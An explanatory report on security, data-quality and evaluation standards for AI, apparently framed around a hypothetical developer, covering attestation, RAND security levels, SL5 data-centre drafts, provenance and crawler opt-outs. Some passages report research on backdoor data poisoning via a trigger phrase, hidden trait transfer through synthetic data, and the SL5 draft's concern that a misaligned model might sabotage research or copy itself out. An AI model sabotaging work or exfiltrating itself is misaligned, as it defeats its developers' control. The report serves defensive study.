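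The agreed terms help Brindle compare contracts, but they do not settle who is responsible for each task. Guo and Tomlinson give two examples of problems that each party might leave to the other. If nobody clears a GPU's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains. And a customer with full control of a rented server might implant code in its firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, where it can survive a complete wipe of the disks. Brindle cannot check the firmware of a server it has not yet rented, so the contract should require the provider to do it.

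ISO/IEC 27017, a code of practice for cloud security, addresses this problem. It gives separate guidance to customers and providers, and its 2015 edition added seven cloud controls to the general list. One is that both sides should agree on and document who does what. Others cover keeping customers separate from each other and returning or removing a customer's data when the contract ends. The control on returning or removing data would cover Brindle's leftover checkpoints.

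### Timing a training run

MLCommons runs MLPerf Training, a benchmark of how fast hardware and software can train a model. The number of examples processed per second would be a simpler measure, but a misleading one. Suppose system A processes 1,000 examples a second and needs 10 million of them to train a good model. System B processes 1,300 a second by handling them in larger batches, but therefore needs 15 million. A finishes in 10,000 seconds and B in about 11,500, even though B processes 30% more examples per second.

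MLPerf therefore fixes the task and the result, and times what lies between:

1. MLCommons chooses a dataset, a reference model and a quality target. For a language model, the target is a measure of how well it predicts text that it has not seen.
2. The company submitting a result starts the clock and trains the model, testing it at set intervals.
3. The clock stops when the model reaches the target.
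4. Training involves chance, so the company repeats the run several times, discards the fastest and slowest times and averages the rest.
5. Other submitters can examine the code and challenge the result before publication.

In the "closed" division, all participants train the same model in essentially the same way, which makes it a fair test of hardware. The "open" division allows other models and methods.

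This is a much better basis for comparing clusters than a chip's advertised peak speed. But suppliers spend weeks tuning their systems for tasks they know in advance, so Brindle should expect worse performance when it trains its own model on default settings. The timed runs are also far shorter than a full training run, so they are weak evidence of how a cluster handles two months of failures. The quality target measures accuracy, so a model can reach it and still be dangerous or unfair.

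### Security management and baseline requirements

ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard that cloud customers ask about most, is a management system standard like ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to their information and chooses controls to reduce them. It then compares its choices with the 93 controls listed in an annex and has to justify any it leaves out. After that, it carries out internal audits and management reviews and makes corrections, all of which a certifier can check.

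An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers only the parts of the business that the provider chose to include. If those are its head office and billing system, the certificate gives little assurance about the building that houses Brindle's GPUs. The provider also decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies can protect the same model very differently. ISO/IEC 27017 doesn't remove these limits, because it consists mostly of recommendations and providers usually add its controls to an ISO/IEC 27001 certification.

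The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is more specific to AI. It has 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles include tracking and protecting assets, securing the infrastructure and the supply chain, documenting data and models, monitoring behaviour, and disposing of data and models properly. An earlier version had 72 requirements under these principles, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025).

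ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any standards that conflict with it. It applies to systems intended for deployment and is not meant for academics who build models only for research. ETSI has a separate specification on how to assess conformity.

Much of EN 304 223 would be familiar to any security engineer, but it also covers threats that hardly exist for ordinary software, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. This makes it more useful to Brindle than ISO/IEC 27001 alone. It is a baseline, and ETSI does not present it as protection against the best attackers.

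In 2026 ETSI added TS 104 033, a specification for the platforms on which AI runs. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that it prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have complete control of a machine. It also covers the isolation of customers who share a GPU, the recovery of training after an attack, and logs that an intruder cannot alter undetected. An assessor can test these product properties directly, which is harder to do with a company's approach to risk.

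### How attestation works

Attestation is signed evidence of what a machine is and what it is running. It lets Brindle check a particular server when needed, whereas a certificate describes what an auditor saw on a few days of the year. The IETF set out the general scheme in RFC 9334, an informational document from 2023. The machine is the "attester", a "verifier" judges its evidence, and a "relying party" decides how to act on the result.

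Suppose Brindle has encrypted its weights and wants to release the key only to a genuine GPU server running approved software.

1. The chipmaker builds a secret signing key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. It also publishes reference values, the digital fingerprints of its approved firmware.
2. When the server starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware before running it.
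3. Brindle's key server sends a random number that it has never used before, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
4. The server returns the fingerprints and the random number, signed with the built-in key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the number, and compares the fingerprints with the reference values and with Brindle's own policy.
6. If everything matches, Brindle sends the decryption key, locked so that only the environment that passed the check can open it.

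The last detail matters, because otherwise an attacker could pass the test on an honest machine and use the key on another.

Confidential computing builds on this to keep data encrypted and isolated from the cloud provider's staff and software while a program uses it. On current GPUs, the main processor usually takes part too. Brindle's program runs in a protected area of the main processor, checks the GPU's evidence and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU.

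*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, identifies several gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs still rely on the main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. Commercial suppliers do not claim that their products withstand physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to leak the weights by combining operations that are each authorised.

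The exclusion of physical attacks is serious when the machines are in someone else's building. In October 2025, academics demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract keys that processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. Attestation is still worth having, since most attackers never get near the hardware. But it shows only that the approved code is running, so a server will pass every check even if Brindle's approved code has a bug that copies the weights to a public folder.

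### RAND's five security levels

Standards like these do not specify how much security a developer needs. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker operation each should stop. It also described a benchmark system for each level, which includes the measures of the levels below it.

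| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures | Standards and rules it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs | First stage of a US government "zero trust" model |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interface to the weights, two independent layers of security | NIST SP 800-171 |
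| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers | FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest cloud baseline |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information |

RAND includes existing standards among its requirements. A provider with FedRAMP High approval has met one item in the SL4 list and would still need to meet the rest.

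The limit on output at SL4 works because model files are large. Copying S bytes through a connection that carries B bits a second takes 8S ÷ B seconds. A 2-terabyte model could be copied through a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour. If the hardware allows only one megabit a second, copying it takes 185 days, so somebody might notice the theft before it finishes. That rate is enough for roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, so the model can still serve some customers. The protection is weaker for smaller models, since a 140-gigabyte model, which might be Brindle's size, could be copied in 13 days.

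Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful and practical, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less on the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The levels are therefore based on informed opinion, not on tests of which attackers systems at each level can withstand. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. But developers and governments can use the levels to state which attackers they are preparing for, which an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not let them do. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapts the method to research ideas, which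 are harder to protect because someone can pass one on in a short conversation.

### Standards for high-security AI data centres

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It named the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to lead the work in collaboration with industry. NIST (2026) set out its approach in March: a workshop, an analysis of gaps in existing standards, a baseline standard with optional additions for higher security, and an "overlay" that adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular setting. It also promised to weigh security against construction delays and inconvenience for staff.

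Outside researchers had already argued for something similar. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found no security standard specifically for AI data centres and recommended one that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in phases. Companies bear only part of the harm from a theft that damages national security, so they will probably spend too little on preventing it. Governments could use a standard to set conditions for purchases and exports, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers what security measures they have taken.

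The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined whether the most widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and the main NIST documents, suit a data centre where one company trains frontier models. It found that the standards were not designed for this purpose, though many of their controls still apply.

Security teams usually inspect what enters and leaves a network, but most of the data in a training cluster moves between accelerators, much too fast for the usual inspection tools. Conventional standards treat a checkpoint as a backup file, although it is also a portable copy of the model. The management network also needs more protection, because an intruder there could reach the whole cluster.

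NIST's own analysis followed on 27 July 2026, with comments due by 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide the computing environment into four zones (computing, storage, access and management) and go through the threats to each. Their recommendations include checking every request instead of trusting anything inside the network, logging queries and responses, and requiring a person's approval before a model goes into production. They leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. The draft, which is groundwork for a standard, concludes that AI data centres still lack established security standards and guidelines.

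The most detailed text so far is the SL5 draft, which a task force published as version 0.1 in March 2026 as an overlay on SP 800-53. The task force has a technical group of about 100 members, including engineers from frontier AI companies, and the people it acknowledges include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

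The draft is designed to resist an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It requires the developer to cut its network off from the outside world and to put any system that handles the weights directly in a "weight enclave" within that network. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks.

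That would be a major change, because companies have started to spread training over several sites when one cannot supply enough power. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres by dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. If disks carried the data instead, the sites might exchange updates only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make distributed training infeasible, and list as an open question whether encryption could secure long-distance links well enough to keep it feasible. If it cannot, a developer may have to choose between meeting SL5 and doing its largest training runs.

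Despite its title, the SL5 document is not a voluntary consensus standard, because the task force selected its own participants and no recognised body has approved the text. It could still contribute to one. NIST held its workshop in July 2026, with talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for the government's own standard. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed an SL5 design for facilities that run finished models, using "data diodes", devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. NIST does not appear to have published the baseline standard by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan.

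### Limits of a secure facility

A data centre can meet all of these standards and still be used to train an unsafe model. Suppose Brindle's provider has a Class 4 building, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers it, and GPUs that pass attestation. If Brindle trains its model on instructions for making nerve agents, nothing in those standards will stop it, and attestation will confirm that the training code ran as Brindle intended. EN 304 223 addresses the model most directly, through its principles on testing and monitoring, but it is about security, and a model that is secure against attackers can still harm its users.

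Brindle also plans to publish its weights. After that, as RAND points out, guarding particular copies no longer has any value. Security still matters before the release, when an intruder could tamper with the training data or the unfinished model. Users who download the files need another way to check that nobody has altered them, such as a digital signature.

Ordinary certification checks whether a company manages the risks it has identified. For a company that keeps its weights secret, the main weakness is that certifiers do not test its defences against attackers as capable as those it may face, which could include a team of a thousand experts. IAPS notes that even government systems built for high security are often breached. A developer that formally met SL5 would therefore still have reason to doubt that it could keep out a determined state.

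According to the SL5 draft, a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might also sabotage research from inside the network or try to copy itself out. The task force expects many of the defences against spies to work against such models too, but it has left measures specific to them for a later version. Staff may also be a threat, and a private company cannot investigate them as thoroughly as a government can before granting a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that adequate vetting may require classified contracts or new legal powers.

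## What do standards say about training data?

A hospital considering Brindle's model might ask how good the training text was, where it came from and whether Brindle had permission to use it. SC 42's standards cover quality, OASIS and MLCommons have formats for recording where data came from, and the IETF is designing a way for websites to state what AI developers may do with their pages.

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

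SC 42's main work on training data is the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The descriptions of Parts 1 to 5 below are based on iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. ISO lists Part 6 as published too.

| Part | Subject | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | Terms | Concepts, examples and how the parts fit together |
| 2 (2024) | Measures | Quality characteristics, ways to measure them and guidance on reporting |
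| 3 (2024) | Management | Requirements for setting up, running and improving a process for managing data quality |
| 4 (2024) | Process | Guidance on acquiring, preparing, labelling and evaluating data, for several types of machine learning |
| 5 (2025) | Governance | How an organisation's directors oversee all of this |
| 6 | Visualisation | A framework for presenting data quality visually |

Brindle would use Part 2 to choose its measures and Part 4 to organise its labelling. If it wanted a certificate, it would use Part 3, which companies such as SGS certify against. Part 3 contains no metrics, so a certifier would mainly check whether Brindle has a working process for managing quality.

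ISO/IEC 8183, a ten-page standard, divides the life of data in an AI system into stages, from acquisition to decommissioning, and identifies what to do at each. The later stages are easy to neglect. If Brindle deletes a website's text after the site's owner complains, that doesn't change any models already trained on the text, so Brindle also needs to know which models those are.

### Scoring five forum posts

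The final draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), has 23 quality characteristics. Fourteen come from an older standard for data of any kind, including accuracy, completeness and traceability. SC 42 added nine more, such as balance, diversity and representativeness. Most of the measures are simple ratios, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain:

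Score = number of items that meet a requirement ÷ number of items to which it applies

Suppose Brindle wants to train a small spam filter to clean its text, and pays someone to label five forum posts.

| Post | Text | Language | Date | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great recipe, thanks | en | 2 March 2024 | Not spam |
| 2 | Buy cheap pills now | en | (missing) | Not spam |
| 3 | Wo ist der Bahnhof? | de | 19 November 2023 | Not spam |
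| 4 | Win a free phone | English | 7 January 2025 | Spam |
| 5 | The museum opens at ten | en | 30 June 2024 | (missing) |

Leaving out the post numbers, the table has 20 cells.

- Value completeness: 18 of the 20 cells have an entry, or 90%.
- Record completeness: 3 of the 5 posts have no gaps, or 60%.
- Label completeness: 4 of the 5 posts have a label, or 80%.
- Syntactic accuracy of the language column, which should contain two-letter codes: 4 of 5, or 80%.
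- Label accuracy: 3 of the 4 labels agree with a careful second reader, or 75%.

The same two gaps lower value completeness by 10 points and record completeness by 40. "English" counts as a syntactic error even though it is true. The wrong label on the pills advertisement does not affect the completeness scores, although it would harm the filter more than a missing date would.

### Who sets the pass mark

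Part 2 lets each organisation select the characteristics and measures that suit its purpose and set its own acceptance criteria, which need not be numbers. The five posts would pass if Brindle required 85% value completeness but fail if it required 85% record completeness. Brindle could also decide not to measure label accuracy, and then a quarter of its labels could be wrong without breaking any requirement it had set.

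So conformity means Brindle has defined what it needs and checked its data against that, but the data may still be poor. This design is sensible because a spam filter can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a cancer detector, and no committee could choose one threshold for both. But a customer should ask for Brindle's thresholds and results as well as its certificate.

The standard also doesn't fully specify how to count some things. For instance, someone has to decide which values are syntactically accurate. Jung and colleagues say few organisations use the measures because of gaps like this. They wrote software for 20 measures from the 5259 series and an older ISO/IEC standard. The software can learn what valid data look like from a clean sample, so nobody has to write rules by hand.

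They then deliberately corrupted up to half of the values in the affected columns of synthetic patient records and had a model predict which patients had fallen. The model's score for ranking patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, dropped from 0.879 to 0.776. Nearly all the quality scores that reacted to the errors also dropped. This is decent evidence that the measures detect damage that makes a model's predictions worse, at least in tables with deliberately planted errors.

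Some of the measures gave misleading results, though. In a table of hospital data, typos raised one consistency score, because that score is higher when more values are unique and each typo created a new value. The syntactic accuracy score barely changed when the team replaced correct values with wrong ones from the same column, since the wrong ones were still valid entries, so someone who understands the data has to choose the measures.

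### Records of where data came from

Dataset suppliers may each describe the origins of their data differently. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote its Data Provenance Standards to make these descriptions uniform. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 of the alliance's affiliates, including Walmart, Pfizer and Mastercard, drew up version 1.0.0, which came out in July 2024.

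Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas the standards cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Lineage means what has happened to the data over time. If Brindle licensed posts from a forum, the record would name the forum's owner, give the dates of the posts, note that a contractor had removed email addresses, and state that the licence allows training but not resale. A customer's software could then automatically reject the dataset if the restrictions ruled out the customer's purpose. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes how IBM tested the standards in its own procedure for clearing new datasets.

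In March 2025, OASIS (2025) announced that a new committee would develop the Alliance's work into formal standards, with Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat as sponsors. The committee's draft, Data Provenance Metadata 1.0, is dated 7 May 2026. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) describes more than 150 "deep dives" behind the draft and invites comments from anyone until 12 June. OASIS appears not to have published a final version by early December.

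The thread that begins with Bobbitt (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, lists eight voting members, six of whom voted yes. Three of the six worked for Cisco, two for a data company called Blue Street Data and one for IBM. The ballot only sent the draft out for comment, and the other two members may not have got round to voting, but three companies is still very few for a standard meant for every industry.

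The data supplier also fills in the record and may get it wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that over 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites and that more than half of the licence labels there were wrong. A common format makes such errors easier to find, but someone still has to check the records for them.

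NISO (2026), which writes information standards for US libraries and publishers, announced in October that it would develop a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems.

### What a Croissant record contains

MLCommons' Croissant is a format for describing datasets so that engineers can find them and load them without writing new code for each one. Version 1.0 came out in March 2024. Croissant extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines. Hugging Face and Kaggle, two large sites for sharing datasets, produce Croissant records for many of the datasets they host.

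Here is a shortened record for Brindle's forum posts.

| Property | Brindle's entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| name | forum-posts-2026 | Identifies the dataset in searches and citations |
| creator | Brindle | Shows who made it |
| license | CC BY 4.0 | Gives the terms for reuse |
| contentUrl | The address of posts.csv | Tells software where to fetch the file |
| sha256 | A fingerprint of 64 characters | Lets software check that the file has not changed |
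| recordSet | posts | Groups the fields that make up one post |
| field | text, from the column "body" | Tells software which column contains the posts |
| dataType | Text | Tells software how to read the column |

The fingerprint is useful because it changes completely if a single character in the file changes. It doesn't help if the file was already bad when Brindle took the fingerprint.

Croissant's core properties are of little use to a lawyer who needs to know how Brindle got the posts, though an extension for responsible AI adds fields on collection, labelling and known biases. The Data & Trust Alliance's metadata is more useful than Croissant to the lawyer but less useful to the engineer. Their needs overlap, and the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, has matched some fields in Hugging Face's dataset descriptions to the provenance standards so that suppliers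 don't have to enter the same facts twice. Longer documentation for human readers, such as NIST's draft template for datasets, can accompany either kind of metadata.

Both formats normally describe a whole dataset, which works well for posts from one forum. For text from the open web, Brindle could list the source as "public web crawl", which is true but gives little information.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

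Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI developers, have had a convention for staying away from pages since 1994. A site owner puts a file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. The IETF published a formal specification, RFC 9309, in 2022. A short file might look like this, with an invented crawler called TrainBot:

```
User-agent: TrainBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
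Disallow: /private/
```

1. Before fetching any pages, the crawler requests robots.txt.
2. It looks for a group of rules under its own name. If there is none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk.
3. For each page, it applies the rule whose path matches the most characters of the page's address.
4. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

TrainBot should not crawl any of this site, and other crawlers should avoid only the private folder. If the site has no robots.txt, a crawler may fetch everything. If the server reports an internal error, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits.

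The design of robots.txt was reasonable when the main worry was that crawlers would overload small servers. It suits AI training poorly because its rules cover fetching a page, not what happens to the page afterwards. An owner who wants to appear in search results has to allow the search engine's crawler, and the same copy can then end up in a training set. Google lets site owners refuse some AI uses and stay in search by blocking a separate name, Google-Extended, but owners have to learn each company's names and keep up with new ones. The file is also controlled by whoever runs the site, so if someone copies a novelist's story to another site, that site's rules apply to the copy.

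### The IETF's AI preferences

An IETF working group is developing a vocabulary for stating what people may use content for. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, a draft from September, have three categories:

- `train-ai`: using the content to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- `ai-use`: giving the content to a generative model when the user did not supply it, as a chatbot does when it looks something up.
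- `search`: using the content to direct people to its original location, with excerpts but without generated summaries.

The owner can set each category to "y" or "n". Software treats anything else as "unknown". A companion draft explains how to attach the statement to content, through robots.txt or the headers a server sends with a page.

| Statement | Training | Search |
|---|---|---|
| `train-ai=n, search=y` | Disallowed | Allowed |
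| `train-ai=n` | Disallowed | Unknown |
| `train-ai=no` | Unknown | Unknown |
| `Train-AI=n, search=y` | Unknown | Unknown |
| `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` | Allowed | Unknown |

One wrong capital letter in a category's name can therefore turn a refusal into an unknown preference, and the draft takes no position on what a developer should do in that case. When two separate statements conflict, for example one from the author and one from the site, the more restrictive one applies. When entries within a single statement conflict, the last one applies.

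The definitions allow more model training than site owners might expect. The search category overrides the other two, so a site that publishes the first statement in the table still lets a search company train AI models on its pages, provided that only the search service uses those models. Training a model that performs only non-generative tasks does not count as "AI training" either, so `train-ai=n` would not cover Brindle's spam filter. However, a disputed clause would require developers who distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data or indicate which uses are consistent with them, which would be a substantial job for Brindle.

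The group has struggled to agree. The chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus after a meeting in July 2025, according to *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) by Open Future, whose proposal was the starting point for the vocabulary. But a formal call for consensus failed, according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), which is AI-generated. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) explains how the group moved from categories based on what goes into an AI system to categories based on what comes out. That approach also proved difficult, and by March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms. Search is especially difficult. Site owners worry that search engines will list them only if they consent to training, but AI is now so much a part of ordinary search that the two are hard to separate in a definition.

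IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* gave August 2026 as the target for both the vocabulary and the draft on attaching preferences. The draft on attaching preferences had expired by July, and the September version of the vocabulary carries a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds terms and prices. The RSL Collective, whose supporters include Reddit and Yahoo, published version 1.0 of this industry specification in December 2025, and sites can use it now.

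A site owner adds a "License" line to robots.txt that points to a second file. That file lists the uses, such as search or AI training, that the owner permits or prohibits for particular pages. It also states what the owner wants in return, such as a credit, a subscription or a fee for each crawl. A crawler that accepts the terms can get a digital token from a licence server and send it with each page request.

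None of these signals can stop a crawler by itself, because whoever runs the crawler decides whether its software acts on them. RFC 9309 warns that its rules are not a form of access control, and Keller and Thomson state that preferences "are not a security mechanism". RSL comes closest to enforcement, because a server can refuse any crawler without a valid token. But the server has to recognise the crawler first, so one that passes itself off as an ordinary browser may get the page anyway.

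EU copyright law can give an opt-out signal legal force. It lets rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining, and for online works they should do so in a machine-readable way. A developer who ignores a valid reservation may be infringing copyright. Without an IETF standard, courts and companies have to work out which signals count as valid reservations.

### European drafts and Chinese thresholds

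The EU's AI Act, as Jung and colleagues summarise it, requires the data used for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee is drafting two standards to support this requirement, prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets and prEN 18283 on managing bias.

The committee could not simply reuse the ISO/IEC 5259 series, because an organisation following it starts from its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect the people a system might harm. Suppose Brindle's spam filter wrongly deletes 2% of posts in standard English and 8% of posts in a regional dialect. If most posts are in standard English, the overall error rate looks fine, and a company interested only in clean text might not investigate further. An assessment of bias would have to reveal the fourfold difference,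 and for that Brindle needs to know which posts are in dialect. For ethnicity or health, the equivalent information is sensitive personal data that the Act allows developers to use only under strict safeguards.

CEN adopted Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series unchanged in May 2025, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That made it a European standard but not a harmonised one, so companies that follow it are not legally presumed to meet the Act. A Chinese standards official said in November 2026 that EU bodies had adopted Part 4, which China led, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. The article by 付 does not name the bodies, and such a reference would not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

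China has gone further in setting numerical thresholds. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document for generative AI services that requires developers to sample each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, they must exclude the source. They must check again after collection. To assess the whole collection, people must inspect at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must pass. The same person cannot both label data and review the labels, and a reviewer must approve every item labelled for safety.

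Two Chinese national standards followed, GB/T 45652 on the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data and GB/T 45674 on the security of data annotation. Both took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks them as recommended, but a company must submit a safety assessment to the regulator to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, so it has good reason to follow them.

An assessor can check thresholds like these, which ISO/IEC leave to the user. However, the Chinese definition of harmful content includes material the state considers subversive, so a high score partly measures censorship. The limits are also fairly loose at scale. A 96% pass rate allows 20 million failing documents in a collection of 500 million.

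### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. SC 42's project on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 42103, was at the committee stage in June 2026. It will be a Technical Report, an overview without requirements.

Checking the content of synthetic data may not be enough. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, although the lists contained no reference to owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model, so it would help Brindle to know exactly which model produced a dataset. The AI Alliance's recommended dataset descriptions include a value for machine-generated text, which does not by itself identify the model.

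### Do the measures suit text from the web?

Part 2 in principle covers documents as well as tables, but many of its measures fit labelled data much better. The balance measures that Jung and colleagues list from Part 2 concern the brightness and resolution of images, the number of images in each category and the boxes people draw around objects. Their software treats every dataset as a table.

A language model learns from raw text mostly by predicting the next token, so the text needs no labels and label accuracy can't be measured. Typos in forum posts are not clearly errors, since the model will have to understand users who make them. Representativeness is measured against a population, and nobody has settled what that population is for a general-purpose model. It could be everything people have written, everyone who might use the model or all the tasks they might bring to it. Jung and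 colleagues list representativeness among the measures that software cannot calculate without an expert's judgement.

Other characteristics carry over reasonably well. Brindle can look for near-identical pages under similarity, check the age of its text under currentness and search for personal details under identifiability.

Computing time is a problem mainly for the hardest measure, semantic accuracy, which means whether the data are true. Nearly all of the measures that Jung and colleagues timed took less than two minutes on a table of 41 million New York taxi trips. For semantic accuracy, their software uses a language model to check each record, which takes about 30 milliseconds, so the full table would take roughly two weeks. At the same speed, 500 million web pages would take almost six months. Brindle could use more machines, but it would still have to decide what "true" means for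 a poem, an advertisement or an argument about religion.

Builders of large text collections usually judge quality by training small models on different versions of the collection and keeping the version that gives the best results. Unlike the ratios, this method tests the data against the builders' purpose, though the result depends on which tests they use. SC 42 approved a project on developing text collections for language systems, ISO/IEC TS 26320, which had only just begun in June 2026. That project would be a suitable place to standardise such comparisons.

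### Poisoned and dangerous text

None of the 23 characteristics in Part 2 is named for deliberate tampering. The closest are credibility, traceability and auditability, which help an investigator who already suspects a source. Averages across a dataset are poor at detecting an attack that uses only a few documents. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model or its training set.

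If 250 of the 500 million documents in Brindle's collection were like these, 99.99995% of it would still be clean. The Chinese inspection of 4,000 random items would have about a 0.2% chance of including even one of them (4,000 × 250 ÷ 500 million). The experiment shows that a tiny share of bad data can matter, yet it would barely affect quality scores, because they measure shares. But gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant something subtler in a much larger model.

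Fingerprints can protect datasets that are lists of web addresses from one type of attack, in which someone who controls an address changes its content after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that $60 spent on expired web domains would have let them replace 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. A fingerprint of each image would expose the replacement, but a fingerprint of the file containing the list would not, because the list stays the same. Security standards such as ETSI's EN 304 223 cover other forms of poisoning. EN 304 223 treats poisoning as a threat to manage but cannot offer a reliable test for it.

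These standards are even further from measuring whether data contains dangerous knowledge. A manual for making a pathogen more infectious would score highly on quality if it were accurate, complete and well documented, and its author might have permitted its use in training. The Chinese rules do require content screening, but mainly for material that is illegal, discriminatory or politically unacceptable, which a legitimate virology paper is not.

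Removing such material can work. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and they performed about as well on other tasks. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, but could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that would remain in place after Brindle publishes its weights and loses control of them. A standard could require developers to report whether they filtered for such material and how they tested the result. It should not require them to publish what they removed, since that would show attackers which texts to look for.

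## Can evaluation datasets and tests be standardised?

Suppose Brindle tells the hospital that its model scores 90% on medical questions, and a rival claims 92%. The hospital can't tell which model is better, because the firms may have used different questions or marked half-right answers differently. A standard could specify the terms, the metrics, the test procedure, the contents of test reports or the test items. ISO and IEC have mostly worked on the first four, while consortia and research groups supply most of the items.

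### Two spam filters and four metrics

Metrics are the most settled part. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), numbered TS 4213, defines the usual ones for models that sort things into classes. Suppose Brindle tries two spam filters on the same 1,000 posts, of which 100 are spam. The results make up a "confusion matrix" for each filter:

| Outcome | Filter A | Filter B |
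|---|---|---|
| Spam caught (true positives, TP) | 60 | 90 |
| Spam missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 10 |
| Good posts deleted (false positives, FP) | 10 | 60 |
| Good posts kept (true negatives, TN) | 890 | 840 |

Brindle can calculate four metrics from these counts.

| Metric | Formula | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all posts | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 60.0% |
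| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| F1 score | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 70.6% | 72.0% |

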